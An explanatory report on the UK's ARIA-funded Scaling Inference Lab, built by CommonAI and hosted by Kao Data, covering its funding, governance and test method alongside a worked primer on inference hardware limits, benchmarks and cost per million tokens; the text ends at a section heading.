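# The UK's Scaling Inference Lab and its host, Kao Data

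## The October 2026 agreement and who is behind it

The Scaling Inference Lab is a British testbed for new AI hardware. Its engineers fit technology that nobody has yet proved at scale, such as a new chip or a new kind of network, into an otherwise working system and run real AI models on the result. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state research funder, pays for most of this work. CommonAI, a non-profit engineering company launched in 2025, builds and runs the lab. In October 2026 CommonAI chose Kao Data, a private company that develops and operates data centres, to host the lab.

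*Inference* is running a trained AI model to produce answers, as opposed to training it. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one. An *accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, most commonly a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Accelerators sit in servers, which sit in a *rack*, a cabinet with its own power, cooling and network connections. A *cluster* is a set of connected machines that work together, though ARIA and CommonAI also use the word for each of the lab's numbered test systems. *Colocation* means renting space, power and cooling for one's own machines in someone else's data centre.

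The lab concentrates on inference because of its running costs. Training a model takes a large amount of computing up front, while inference costs rise with use and continue for as long as the service runs (IT Brief UK, *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab*, 2026). CommonAI (2026) attributes most of AI's computing cost and energy use to inference but gives no figure. A start-up with a cheaper way to do inference faces another problem, which *Scaling Compute*, the web page of ARIA's hardware programme, gives as the reason for the lab. Large, closed systems dominate the market, and a small company with one good component has no open platform on which to show it working.

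### What CommonAI and Kao Data agreed

Kao Data (2026) announced the agreement from London through PR Newswire on 21 October, though its own website dates the announcement 20 October. CommonAI will install systems in a data centre that Kao Data operates. This is a form of colocation, in which the tenant brings the computers and the landlord supplies the building, electricity and cooling.

The published summary contains one number. In the version on a German financial news site, *CommonAI selects Kao Data to host the UK's Scaling Inference Lab* (2026), the text breaks off after saying that CommonAI "will deploy at least five", so it is unclear what the number counts. Five clusters would be one more than the four for which ARIA lists a technology partner. Five racks would fit *Scaling Compute* (10 September 2026), in which ARIA promises a new experimental rack every six months. At that pace,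 the fifth would arrive two years after the first. The two readings may amount to much the same thing, since ARIA invites ideas for "a future cluster" and in the next sentence calls the things to be built "future racks".

Neither the headline nor the summary names the site. Kao Data's best-known campus, at Harlow in Essex, is the obvious guess because the company already concentrates AI and research computing there, but the lab could be elsewhere. Data Centre Solutions' *Kao Data expands UK data centre footprint with 16MW facility in Slough* describes a second location west of London, and Kao Data plans further data centres at Park Royal, in west London, and in Greater Manchester. The headline and summary also omit how much power Kao Data has set aside for the lab and the tenancy's start date, length and price. The power figure would be the most informative of these, since it would limit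 how many racks CommonAI could run at once and how dense they could be.

A commercial data centre was part of the design from the beginning. When CommonAI announced ARIA's grant in February 2026, it described a laboratory "embedded within real data-centre environments" for researchers, start-ups and larger companies whose AI systems would be used in finance, healthcare, science and national infrastructure. Kao Data provides the data centre under the October agreement. Work may have started before then, because nearly six weeks earlier ARIA wrote that the first cluster "is testing" what older and cheaper GPUs can do. CommonAI's engineers may have begun somewhere else or already been at Kao Data before the announcement, or ARIA may have been describing the cluster's purpose.

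### Who pays, who builds and who decides

Parliament created ARIA through a 2022 Act to fund research too speculative for the ordinary grant system. The agency works through programme directors, each of whom picks a problem and spends a budget on it. Suraj Bramhavar directs Scaling Compute, the programme that includes the lab. It began in 2024 with a deliberately extreme question, whether new hardware could cut the cost of running large-scale AI by a factor of more than a thousand. ARIA at first funded 12 research projects under the programme, including work on new ways of computing, faster chip-to-chip links, and software for predicting how a technology would perform in a full system. The lab came later, once it had become clear that a component could perform well in bench tests but lose its advantage in a full rack.

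ARIA has committed £50 million to the lab, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is adding £20 million, which the government promised in its AI Hardware Plan of June 2026. Private companies are supposed to contribute as well. Each cluster has at least one outside partner. ARIA pays to integrate and test the partner's technology, and expects the partner to match that with money or technical work on the technology. ARIA gives no amounts for these contributions, so the only figures published so far are for public money.

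The partners for the first four clusters are Quettaflop AI, Callosum, Oriole Networks and Lumai. Two larger chip designers, AMD and Tenstorrent, appear on ARIA's page as supporters, not as technology partners for any cluster. AMD's Ralph Wittig offers general encouragement, while Tenstorrent's Wei-Han Lien describes a collaboration with ARIA on an open rack design that would let customers combine parts from several makers.

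CommonAI says that ARIA "will lead and fund" the lab, and that CommonAI will establish and operate it. ARIA says that CommonAI leads the delivery, both day to day and through its own research and engineering. The two descriptions are compatible if ARIA sets the direction and CommonAI does the work, but CommonAI has more discretion than a contractor usually would, because it also runs the process that selects partners for future clusters. ARIA is also a member of CommonAI, which it joined in order to fund the lab.

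In September 2026, ARIA had not yet found a director for the Scaling Inference Lab and was advertising the post. According to the job description, the director will manage the racks and also set the lab's operating model, long-term funding and governance. The lab had £70 million in backing and was looking for a host and a director around the same time. Who would pay for it after the grants was still undecided.

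Kao Data has the narrowest role, which is to house the machines. The announcement's headline and summary don't give it any say in what the lab tests or how. Legal & General (2023) reported in October 2023 that Infratil, an infrastructure investment firm, would hold 53% of Kao Data, Legal & General's own investment arm 32%, and the founding investor Goldacre Noé 15%. Those shares may have changed since.

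### CommonAI

Anthemis, an investment firm that backs young companies, and Cambridge AI Venture Partners launched CommonAI on 16 September 2025. Cambridge AI Venture Partners is a team of four: Sir Andy Hopper, who chairs CommonAI's board, Gavin Ferris, who is its chief executive, Rob Mullins and Mike Halsall. Mullins is the best known of the four outside the industry, as co-designer of the Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. St John's College, Cambridge's *Raspberry Pi creator launches AI organisation to fuel scientific breakthroughs* reports that the Raspberry Pi has sold more than 50 million units.

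CommonAI is a platform with more than one company in it, as Anthemis (2025) described at the launch. CommonAI CIC, the non-profit engineering company, runs the lab. CommonAI Compute Ltd arranges cheaper access to GPUs. Both draw on the Digital Commons, a shared library that is meant to hold models, training data, software and hardware designs. Anthemis also intends to raise a series of venture funds under the CommonAI name.

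CIC stands for community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that serve a public purpose. Such a company trades like any other, but the law ties its assets to its declared purpose, and a regulator supervises it. *Industrial Strategy for the UK*, a paper on the website of the University of Cambridge's computer science department, makes community interest companies central to a plan for national computing infrastructure in which government acts as catalyst and the private sector provides most of the resources. Ferris gave a more practical reason for the form in Tech.eu's report on the launch, *UK-based CommonAI launches to power AI startups with shared compute and IP* (2025), saying that an "unconflicted" company protects its members' interests and makes it easier for them to work together.

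Start-ups, large companies, academics and investors can join CommonAI CIC and choose which engineering programmes to take part in. Members develop technology together and may then build it into their own products and license those commercially. Some of the shared work becomes open source after a set period, when non-members can use it too. *CommonAI* (2026), by Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that designed the structure, lists two programmes in operation by June 2026. The first was the Scaling Inference Lab. The second, High Assurance, deals with AI for uses where an error or a breach of the rules could ruin a business. More than 25 Mishcon de Reya lawyers had worked on the arrangements.

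Neither the launch announcement nor the lawyers' account makes clear whether the waiting period applies to the lab's benchmarks. CommonAI promises "open benchmarks", and a testbed is most useful to buyers when its results come out quickly, but Anthemis describes a Digital Commons whose contents reach members under a time embargo. The two descriptions are compatible if the embargo covers designs and software while test results go straight to the public.

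One founder's investments could also affect the lab's neutrality. In CommonAI's February announcement, Bramhavar called the lab a "rigorous, independent platform" on which start-ups could prove their hardware. A good result there could help a young chip company raise money, and Anthemis, one of CommonAI's two founders, invests in young companies. The overlap looks small for now. Anthemis's first planned fund would back firms that apply AI in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, and such firms use computing hardware but seldom make it. The non-profit company's separate legal status also helps. But the later funds have no such stated limit, and they would give the companies they invest in access to the CommonAI platform. If one of these funds bought into a hardware maker, CommonAI could end up testing a product in which its co-founder held a stake. Mishcon de Reya lists independence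 among the structure's aims but does not describe a rule for that case.

CommonAI was a little over five months old when it received the ARIA grant, and the lab is its first engineering programme, so the case for trusting it rests on its people's earlier work. ARIA points to OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip that checks whether anyone has tampered with a computer's start-up software. lowRISC, another community interest company in Cambridge, incubated the project, and Google and others now deploy the result. Mishcon de Reya, which worked on OpenTitan with members of the Cambridge team, calls it the first commercial chip developed in the open and notes that it ships in Chromebooks.

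This precedent is good evidence that a non-profit company can get competing firms to share engineering work and turn it into a product that people buy. It is weaker evidence that CommonAI can take unfamiliar hardware from a succession of outside companies and get a full rack of it running every six months, because OpenTitan's contributors refined a single small chip over several years.

### From the grant to the first optical system

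Less than a year separates the grant from the announcement of the lab's optical system:

- **26 February 2026.** CommonAI announces ARIA as a member, with an initial grant of £16 million, just under a third of the £50 million commitment.
- **June 2026.** The government publishes its AI Hardware Plan, with at least £20 million more to expand the lab.
- **10 September 2026.** ARIA describes the first three clusters, which cover older GPUs, mixtures of different accelerators, and optical switching between machines.
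- **20–21 October 2026.** Kao Data announces that CommonAI has chosen it as host.
- **November 2026.** The lab's deployment of hardware from Lumai, a company that computes with light, becomes public. ARIA lists Lumai as the partner for a fourth cluster, which had not featured in the September article.

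## What running a language model demands of hardware

Each of the lab's clusters changes one part of an inference system, such as the GPUs or the switches between machines. A better part helps only if the old one was the bottleneck, and the bottleneck changes during a single request.

### One request, two phases

Suppose someone pastes a long document into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Software splits the text into tokens and passes them through the model, which is a stack of layers containing numbers fixed by training, called *weights* or parameters. At each layer, the accelerator multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by the weights and adds up the results. It first has to fetch the weights from memory.

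In the first phase, *prefill*, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the accelerator can work on all its tokens at once. It uses each weight it fetches thousands of times, so fetching takes little of the total time. How soon the answer begins depends mostly on the speed of the arithmetic.

The second phase, *decode*, produces the answer one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the accelerator must finish one before starting another. For every new token it fetches the weights again, and for a single user it does only one multiplication and one addition per weight. The limit is now *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), most of a data-centre GPU's arithmetic units are idle during decode. The imbalance has been growing for years. Between 2012 and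 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

Decode also uses the earlier text, through a step called *attention*. Each layer compares the newest token with the earlier ones and draws information from those that are relevant. For each earlier token, it needs two sets of numbers, a *key* for the comparison and a *value* that carries the information. These don't change as the text grows, so the accelerator stores them in the *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. Prefill fills the cache from the prompt, and each decode step rereads it and adds the newest token's key and value.

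The cache therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates its size for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 pairs of keys and values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. Each token therefore takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, and a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes. Some newer designs compress the keys and values. DeepSeek-V2 needs only about 69,000 bytes per token, but its cache still doubles when the text doubles in length.

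### The speed limits in round numbers

A *dense* model uses all its weights for every token. In this example, the model has 70 billion weights at one byte each, and the accelerator has enough memory to hold them. It reads 4 terabytes a second and performs 1,000 trillion operations a second. These speeds are round figures close to those of NVIDIA's H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes and performs about 990 trillion operations a second.

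For each new token, the accelerator reads 70 billion bytes. At 4 trillion bytes a second, this takes 17.5 milliseconds, so one user can get at most about 57 tokens a second. Each weight also needs a multiplication and an addition, but these 140 billion operations take only 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy less than 1% of the time.

Prefill of a 10,000-token prompt needs 1,400 trillion operations, 10,000 times as many as a single token, and takes 1.4 seconds. Reading the weights once still takes 17.5 milliseconds, so the memory is idle nearly all the time. The 1.4 seconds excludes attention, which would add about 0.13 seconds for a model with Llama 3 70B's layout. The work for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so at 100,000 tokens it would add about 13 seconds to the 14 seconds that the rest of prefill takes.

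Real systems fall short of these limits. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) assumes that a GPU sustains 75% of its advertised bandwidth and 70% of its advertised arithmetic, which would give 43 tokens a second and a two-second prefill. *Speculative decoding* can exceed the 57-token limit. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Erdil estimates that this raises Llama 3 70B's throughput by 66% at the same cost per token, if the large model accepts 80% of the predictions.

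Engineers summarise such limits in the *roofline model*. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a chip's speed cannot exceed its peak arithmetic speed, or its bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte. The accelerator in the example needs 250 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, but decoding for one user involves only two.

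### Serving many users at once

Operators raise that number by *batching*. The accelerator fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of many users' answers. With 100 users, total output rises a hundredfold and nobody waits longer, because the arithmetic for 100 tokens takes 14 milliseconds, less than the 17.5 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. The two times become equal at 125 users. Beyond that, decode is limited by arithmetic rather than memory, and adding users slows everyone's answers without raising total output.

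This holds only while the texts are short. Users share the weights, but each conversation has its own KV cache, and the accelerator has to read all the caches at every step. With Llama 3 70B's layout, a user with 10,000 tokens of text adds 3.3 gigabytes of reading to each step. That reading takes 0.82 milliseconds, while the user's share of the arithmetic takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, so memory remains the limit however many such users join.

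| Users in batch | Short texts: tokens/s each | Short texts: total tokens/s | 10,000-token texts: tokens/s each | 10,000-token texts: total tokens/s | Memory for the long texts' caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 55 | 3 GB |
| 32 | 57 | 1,800 | 23 | 730 | 105 GB |
| 125 | 57 | 7,100 | 8 | 1,000 | 410 GB |
| 250 | 29 | 7,100 | 4.5 | 1,100 | 820 GB |

The last rows for long texts are hypothetical, because no ordinary accelerator has enough memory for the caches. NVIDIA's B200 has 192 gigabytes, which would hold the model and the caches of about 37 of these users.

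So the point at which arithmetic becomes the limit depends on the length of the text. At 1,000 tokens per user, that point rises from 125 users to about 290. Above roughly 1,800 tokens, no batch is large enough to reach it. Singh finds a similar result for the Llama 3 family and concludes that decode is "memory bound everywhere that matters". That is a little too strong for other models. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study, found that arithmetic limited DeepSeek-V3 at large batches and short texts on all three of the conventional memory designs it considered. Erdil adds that DeepSeek's compressed cache reduces memory reads but requires more arithmetic, so arithmetic can become the limit even on long texts. Prefill has exceptions too. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes a separate chip for each phase, found that bandwidth mattered more for prompts as short as 64 tokens.

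Operators have to choose between *throughput*, the total output of the system, and *latency*, the time each user waits. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports measurements from InferenceX, a benchmark run by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In one configuration, raising each user's speed tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut each GPU's output thirtyfold, from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A claim about how many tokens a second a new chip produces therefore means little without the speed each user got.

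If one accelerator handles both phases, a new request's 1.4-second prefill could also hold up every other answer for as long as it takes to generate 80 tokens. Operators can reduce this delay by using software that splits the prefill into smaller pieces, or by running the two phases on different machines.

### Models that use only some of their weights

Ma and Patterson list *mixture-of-experts* models among the trends that make inference harder. In such a model, part of each layer is divided into many blocks of weights, called *experts* (256 in DeepSeek-V3), and a small *router* selects a few of them for each token. The model can have far more weights than it uses for any one token, which saves arithmetic.

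It also saves memory reads, but the saving shrinks as the batch grows. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model used one thirty-second of its weights for each token, ignoring the parts that all tokens share. For a single user, the accelerator would read about 2.2 gigabytes per token instead of 70, and the limit would rise from 57 tokens a second to about 1,800. But different users' tokens go to different experts. If routing is random, Erdil's formula gives the share of experts that a batch needs in this example as 64% for 32 tokens and 87% for 64. *XShare* (2026) reports 62% and 95% for the same batch sizes. A busy server therefore still reads most of the model at every step, although it does only a thirty-second of the arithmetic.

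This makes memory the limit more often. Arithmetic becomes the limit only at a batch of 4,000 tokens, up from 125, even before counting the caches. The same threshold applies to prefill, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens processed on its own would now be limited by memory. *FengHuang* (2025) describes this shift in prefill as models become sparser. A chip whose only advantage is faster arithmetic is less useful for such a model, unless prompts are long or the operator can combine several of them.

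### Long agent sessions

An AI agent calls a model repeatedly, using tools such as web search between calls, and each call includes most of what came before. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median call had 119,000 tokens already in the cache, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens.

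On the example accelerator, again with Llama 3 70B's layout, the cache for such a call takes up 39 gigabytes. Reading it along with the weights lowers the limit for a lone user from 57 tokens a second to 37, so the output takes about six seconds. Prefill of the 875 new tokens takes 0.4 seconds, including attention. If the system has discarded the cache, it must process all the earlier text again, and prefill takes about 36 seconds. The benefit in agent work of hardware built to speed up prefill, such as the optical servers in Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, depends heavily on how often the system discards the cache.

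Providers fairly often have to process the same text again. Zhu and colleagues found 95.7% of input tokens in the cache, but the inputs were so long that the remaining misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as the new text did. Most misses came after a person had paused to read, think and type, by which time the provider had often cleared the cache.

Keeping every cache would take a great deal of memory. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, studied Microsoft's own services. In the company's Deep Research agent, the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the 30th call. Assuming the same 327,680 bytes a token, they estimated that the cache for each of the largest 1% of sessions would exceed an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The model was running for only 5.6% of the time these caches would occupy memory.

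The obvious remedy is to move idle caches to cheaper memory. A standard link between a GPU and its host computer carries about 64 gigabytes a second, so the 39-gigabyte cache could return in 0.6 seconds, whereas rebuilding it would take 36 seconds. The cache must return before decode resumes, because reading it over that link would add 0.6 seconds to every token. Deciding which caches to keep is harder. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) found that in one chat service a five-minute time limit lost 27% of the reuse within conversations, while about half of what remained in storage belonged to conversations that had already ended. The paper suggests that the serving software should notify the storage system when a session ends.

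Storing idle caches at lower precision also helps. Arya and colleagues replayed an hour of Deep Research traffic with a tenth of the memory it would have needed at its peak. Deleting the least recently used caches forced 63% of calls to reprocess their context. Keeping four-bit copies instead cut that share to 13.6%. Even perfect foresight about which caches to delete would have left the share at 31%.

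Some new models avoid much of the growth. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, replaces the growing cache in many of its layers with a summary of fixed size. But to resume from an earlier point in the text, a server needs a copy of the summary from that point. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, one popular serving program saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt, so memory use still rises with length, but more slowly.

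### Why a faster chip may not make a faster system

Many large models don't fit on one accelerator. GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, needs 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or four B200s, not counting memory for caches. Speed is another reason to use several chips. If eight of the example accelerators each hold an eighth of the 70-billion-parameter model, they can read their shares at the same time, in 2.2 milliseconds instead of 17.5. In theory, one user could then get 457 tokens a second.

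But the chips have to combine their partial results before the next calculation can start. Erdil counts four such exchanges in each layer, or 320 per token for an 80-layer model, and gives a formula that puts each at about 9 microseconds among eight GPUs in one server. The exchanges add 2.9 milliseconds per token, which is longer than the reading itself takes, and the speed drops to just under 200 tokens a second. Chips with twice the memory bandwidth would then raise the speed by only 28%, because the exchanges would take as long as before. Chips with twice the arithmetic speed would make no difference to a single user.

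Adding more chips eventually slows generation, because each exchange involves more chips, some of them in other servers. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 24 H100s, at 152 tokens a second. The messages in decode are usually small, so Ma and Patterson argue that designers should care more about the delay on each message than about how much data the network can carry. They also expect mixture-of-experts models to need larger systems and more communication. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes how, at each mixture-of-experts layer, every GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, then collects the results. Any GPU may have to send data to any other, and the amounts change with the text.

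Software can matter as much as the chips. Eight B200s have enough bandwidth to give one GLM-5 user about 3,000 tokens a second at four-bit precision, but the fastest result with conventional software that Shan and colleagues cite is 256. They attribute the gap to delays. A GPU normally runs thousands of small programs in succession for each token, and starting and stopping each one takes time. The newer TileRT software merges them into one program that stays on the GPU. With 8,000 tokens of input and eight-bit precision, it reached 340 tokens a second on B200s, while the best conventional result was 114 on the newer B300.

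That threefold gain comes with lower throughput, because TileRT serves only one request at a time on each eight-GPU server. A conventional system with 12 users produced about 50% more tokens per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* warns that hardware and software rankings can also change when a test replaces fixed-length prompts with agent sessions, where caches grow and requests arrive in bursts.

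## How the lab tests an unproven technology

ARIA's hardware programme initially focused on training and had no testbed. Bramhavar (2023), in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, looked for cheaper ways to do arithmetic using the physics of circuits. A digital chip needs a group of transistors to add two numbers, whereas joining two wires adds their currents. A network of resistors can also multiply, so in principle it could do the multiplying and adding that make up most of a language model's arithmetic. Researchers had projected that such circuits could be more than a thousand times as efficient, though less precise.

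When the programme launched in 2024, it aimed to cut the hardware cost of training large models by a factor of more than 1,000. Most research on AI hardware already dealt with inference, and Bramhavar thought it was neglecting training, which determines what a model can do. ARIA planned to judge progress by the time and cost of three training jobs from MLPerf, the industry's main set of benchmarks. In its September 2026 account, ARIA instead applies the thousandfold cut to the cost of running large-scale AI. IT Brief UK quotes Bramhavar using the same factor when the lab won its first grant.

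ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) lists the programme's 12 research projects. Two of them build software that predicts the speed, power use and cost of future systems. Robert Mullins, later one of the people behind CommonAI, co-leads one of these. Two more deal with moving data, including Alphawave Semi's optical link between chips. The other eight try new ways to compute. Fractile, for example, multiplies numbers inside the memory that stores them, and Normal Computing inverts matrices with networks of coupled oscillators. ARIA received what it called excellent proposals for optical computing but did not fund them. Two years later, the lab chose optical hardware from Lumai for its fourth cluster.

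Most of these projects produce a component, which may bring little benefit if the rest of the system stays the same. ARIA points out that some improvements become more valuable in a full rack. For example, a network with shorter delays does nothing for a single chip but lets more chips share a model. Bramhavar's first remedy was simulation, but a simulator can miss problems its designers didn't think of, so the lab builds the system and measures it.

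The programme moved to inference after it had started. In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) admitted to not foreseeing reasoning models, which need more inference because they generate a lot of text before they answer. Bramhavar asked the research teams whether to replace the cost target with a chip-level one, such as operations per watt. The teams overwhelmingly preferred cost, as long as it covered everything, because chip specifications leave out much of what makes hardware useful.

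### A structured pilot from start to finish

ARIA calls each rack a "structured pilot" of one unproven technology. ARIA's web page for the lab, *The Scaling Inference Lab*, describes the procedure in a few sentences.

An organisation with a technology to test fills in an expression-of-interest form, and CommonAI runs the selection. ARIA's invitation gives no deadline or selection criteria, so applicants can't tell how CommonAI would weigh a nearly finished product against a riskier idea with a larger potential gain.

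Partners can match ARIA's money with technical work, so a start-up short of cash can contribute its engineers' time. The arrangement still suits companies whose hardware nearly works, because ARIA's funding for integration and testing doesn't appear to cover designing and making a new chip.

Engineers then build the new part, which might be an accelerator, a type of memory or a network, into a rack. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell whether the new part caused a slowdown, a crash or a low running cost. But some technologies help only when the parts around them change too. In the earlier example of eight accelerators sharing a model, doubling the memory bandwidth raised the speed by only 28%, because the network was as slow as before. A chip that performs poorly in the lab's rack might do much better in a system designed around it.

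Once the rack works, "actual end users" run AI models on it. Their requests vary in length and arrive in bursts, conditions that a simple bench test leaves out. Users also find out how much of their existing software they have to rewrite.

Finally, the lab compares the whole system with existing commercial ones. ARIA doesn't specify which ones the lab will use, who chooses them, or whether the lab will publish failures. Publishing failures matters a lot to buyers, because if partners could keep bad results private, the published ones would make unproven hardware look better than it is.

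### Budget, schedule and leadership

ARIA's £50 million for the lab is about half of the nearly £100 million for Scaling Compute. ARIA has not published a breakdown of the lab's £70 million in public money or said how long the money should last. If the lab built two racks a year for five years, it would have £7 million per rack, including staff and hosting.

ARIA already promised that pace in June 2026, in *The Scaling Inference Lab*, and repeated the promise in September, but the November version of the page omits the six-month interval without explanation. The lab may be behind schedule, or ARIA may want more time for difficult clusters. Outsiders can't check the pace because ARIA gives no completion dates for the first three clusters.

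The lab's leadership is also changing, because ARIA limits the terms of its programme directors and Bramhavar's is nearly over. ARIA is dividing the work between a director for the lab and a new programme director, who will develop other programmes in the same field. By November, applications for the programme director's post had closed, but ARIA was still advertising the lab post. The new lab director will inherit the four technology partners and the host already chosen.

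The lab does not appear to have published any benchmark results by early December 2026. ARIA's page includes a claim that Lumai's technology cuts a data centre's power consumption by 90% and makes processing 50 times faster, but ARIA doesn't present these figures as the lab's measurements.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

A claim that a new rack beats a commercial one means little unless both run the same model on similar requests. Dense and mixture-of-experts models put different demands on memory and arithmetic, and so do short and long prompts. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so token counts aren't directly comparable across models.

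The comparison also has to control for *precision*, the number of bits that store each weight. If the weights use four bits instead of eight, the accelerator reads half as much data for each token. This can nearly double decode speed, but the coarser numbers may make the answers worse. Testers can require the same precision on both systems or check that the answers are equally good. Checking the answers suits analogue and optical hardware better, since its errors don't correspond neatly to a number of bits.

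Limits on response time can change the result even more. In the MLPerf round of April 2026, NVIDIA reported 2.49 million tokens a second for the model DeepSeek-R1 with no limit, 1.56 million with a limit and 0.25 million with a stricter one. The limits may not account for all of the tenfold drop, because the entries could have used different numbers of GPUs. For another model, GPT-OSS-120B, NVIDIA's result was about 5% higher with a limit than without one. A limit can't make a machine faster, so the set-ups or the tuning probably differed.

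*Utilisation* is the share of a machine's capacity that people use. Benchmarks tend to measure a machine under steady load, but a real service has quiet nights and stops for repairs. Assuming the same utilisation for both systems may favour the new one, which is likely to break down more often. The lab's trials with real users could measure the difference.

Software tuning is the hardest condition to equalise. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* credits software with performance gains of up to 1.6 times between the April and September 2026 rounds. If the lab ran a commercial system on old software, the new technology would look too good. But the new technology's software will be immature, which could hide what the hardware can do. In June, ARIA listed Sequrity.AI as a partner that would optimise the first clusters and help compare them with the best commercial systems. Using one company for both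 jobs saves effort, but a fair test also requires someone to tune the commercial system just as thoroughly.

### Public benchmarks the lab could use

The MLPerf benchmark has well-established rules for such comparisons, which the consortium behind it, MLCommons, describes in *MLPerf Inference*. In the server test for data-centre systems, a program sends requests at random intervals, and the score is the highest request rate the system can sustain within set time limits. For the model Llama 2 70B, the 2024 rules allowed two seconds for the first token and a fifth of a second for each one after that. The answers also had to meet a set quality standard.

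Two other MLPerf rules would suit the lab. MLPerf has a category for experimental hardware, so a company can enter a system that isn't on sale yet. When entrants report power, MLCommons counts only what the entire system draws from the wall during the test, and it doesn't validate a chip's rated power. A system with a low-power accelerator would therefore still show high power use if its servers used a lot of power.

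Entrants can still choose which tests to enter and what equipment to use. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* called the April 2026 results only partially comparable, because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel had used different configurations, models and scenarios, and each promoted the results that favoured it.

A newer version of the benchmark addresses part of this problem. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, first shown in March 2026, plots a system's total output against the speed each user gets, over a range of loads. A buyer can compare systems at the speed a service needs. The test works with any hardware, as long as the system accepts requests through a standard software interface. Companies can submit results at any time instead of twice a year.

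InferenceX is more open about its methods. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that each result links to the exact settings and a public log, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the run. The benchmark reports cost per million tokens, energy per token and tokens per second per megawatt. Its agent test, AgentX, uses the request lengths, pauses and branching of recorded coding sessions but replaces the private text with synthetic text. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes. AgentX also marks each replayed conversation as new so that a system can't reuse the cache from an earlier replay and appear faster than it would be in practice.

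All the chips on the InferenceX list come from NVIDIA, AMD, Google or OpenAI. This supports ARIA's argument that small hardware companies have nowhere to show what their technology can do. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* offers another independent test, which covers speed, cost and power use for single servers, racks and clusters.

ARIA and CommonAI do not appear to have announced which benchmark the lab will use. In February 2025, ARIA offered up to £2 million for one team to track the wider programme's commercial competition until September 2027. The team would measure current models on commercial hardware, with MLPerf as the starting point, and estimate the costs of networks, cooling and energy as well as processors. The example timetable had a new cost assessment every six months, which would put the first in late 2025. ARIA promised public reports but does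 not seem to have published any or named the team.

The lab would gain credibility by adopting an existing benchmark. Outsiders could then compare its racks with commercial systems that others had already tested, without having to trust the lab's choice of competitor.

### What a million tokens costs

Speed and power matter to a buyer mainly because they affect the *total cost of ownership*, which is the purchase price of a system plus the cost of running it over its life. Dividing that total by the number of tokens produced gives the cost per token.

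A hypothetical rack costs £1 million, lasts four years and draws 50 kilowatts. Cooling and other overheads add a fifth (a PUE of 1.2), bringing the total to 60 kilowatts. Over four years that comes to 2.1 million kilowatt-hours, which cost £420,000 at 20p each. The rack can produce 20,000 tokens a second but is in use only 60% of the time, so it averages 12,000 a second and produces 1.51 trillion in four years. The total cost of £1.42 million works out at about 94p per million tokens, of which 66p is hardware and 28p electricity. This assumes that the rack draws full power even when idle, and it leaves out rent, staff and repairs.

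| Change to the example | Hardware, per million tokens | Electricity, per million tokens | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66p | 28p | 94p | – |
| Power falls by 90% | 66p | 3p | 69p | −27% |
| Utilisation rises from 60% to 90% | 44p | 19p | 63p | −33% |
| Rack price halves | 33p | 28p | 61p | −35% |
| Speed doubles at the same price and power | 33p | 14p | 47p | −50% |
| Utilisation falls from 60% to 30% | 132p | 56p | 188p | +100% |

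Lumai's technology is claimed to cut power use by 90%, but that would lower the total cost by only about 27%. That saving would disappear if the low-power rack cost 38% more than the original or produced 27% fewer tokens. Even if electricity were free, the cost would still be 66p, so a thousandfold reduction has to come mostly from cheaper or faster hardware.

Electricity may account for even less of the cost in practice. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Over four years, all running costs would be about 9% of the total, compared with 30% for electricity alone in the example. The building should last longer than four years, so spreading its cost over its full life would raise the 9% somewhat.

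However, a low-power rack also needs less cooling and electrical equipment, and a tenant who pays rent by the kilowatt pays less. At an assumed £1,500 per kilowatt a year, rent would add 20p to the original 94p, and the 90% power cut would then save 38% of the total. The benefit is larger where a data centre can't get more electricity, because the operator could run up to ten low-power racks on the supply that one ordinary rack needs.

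### Comparing with a moving target

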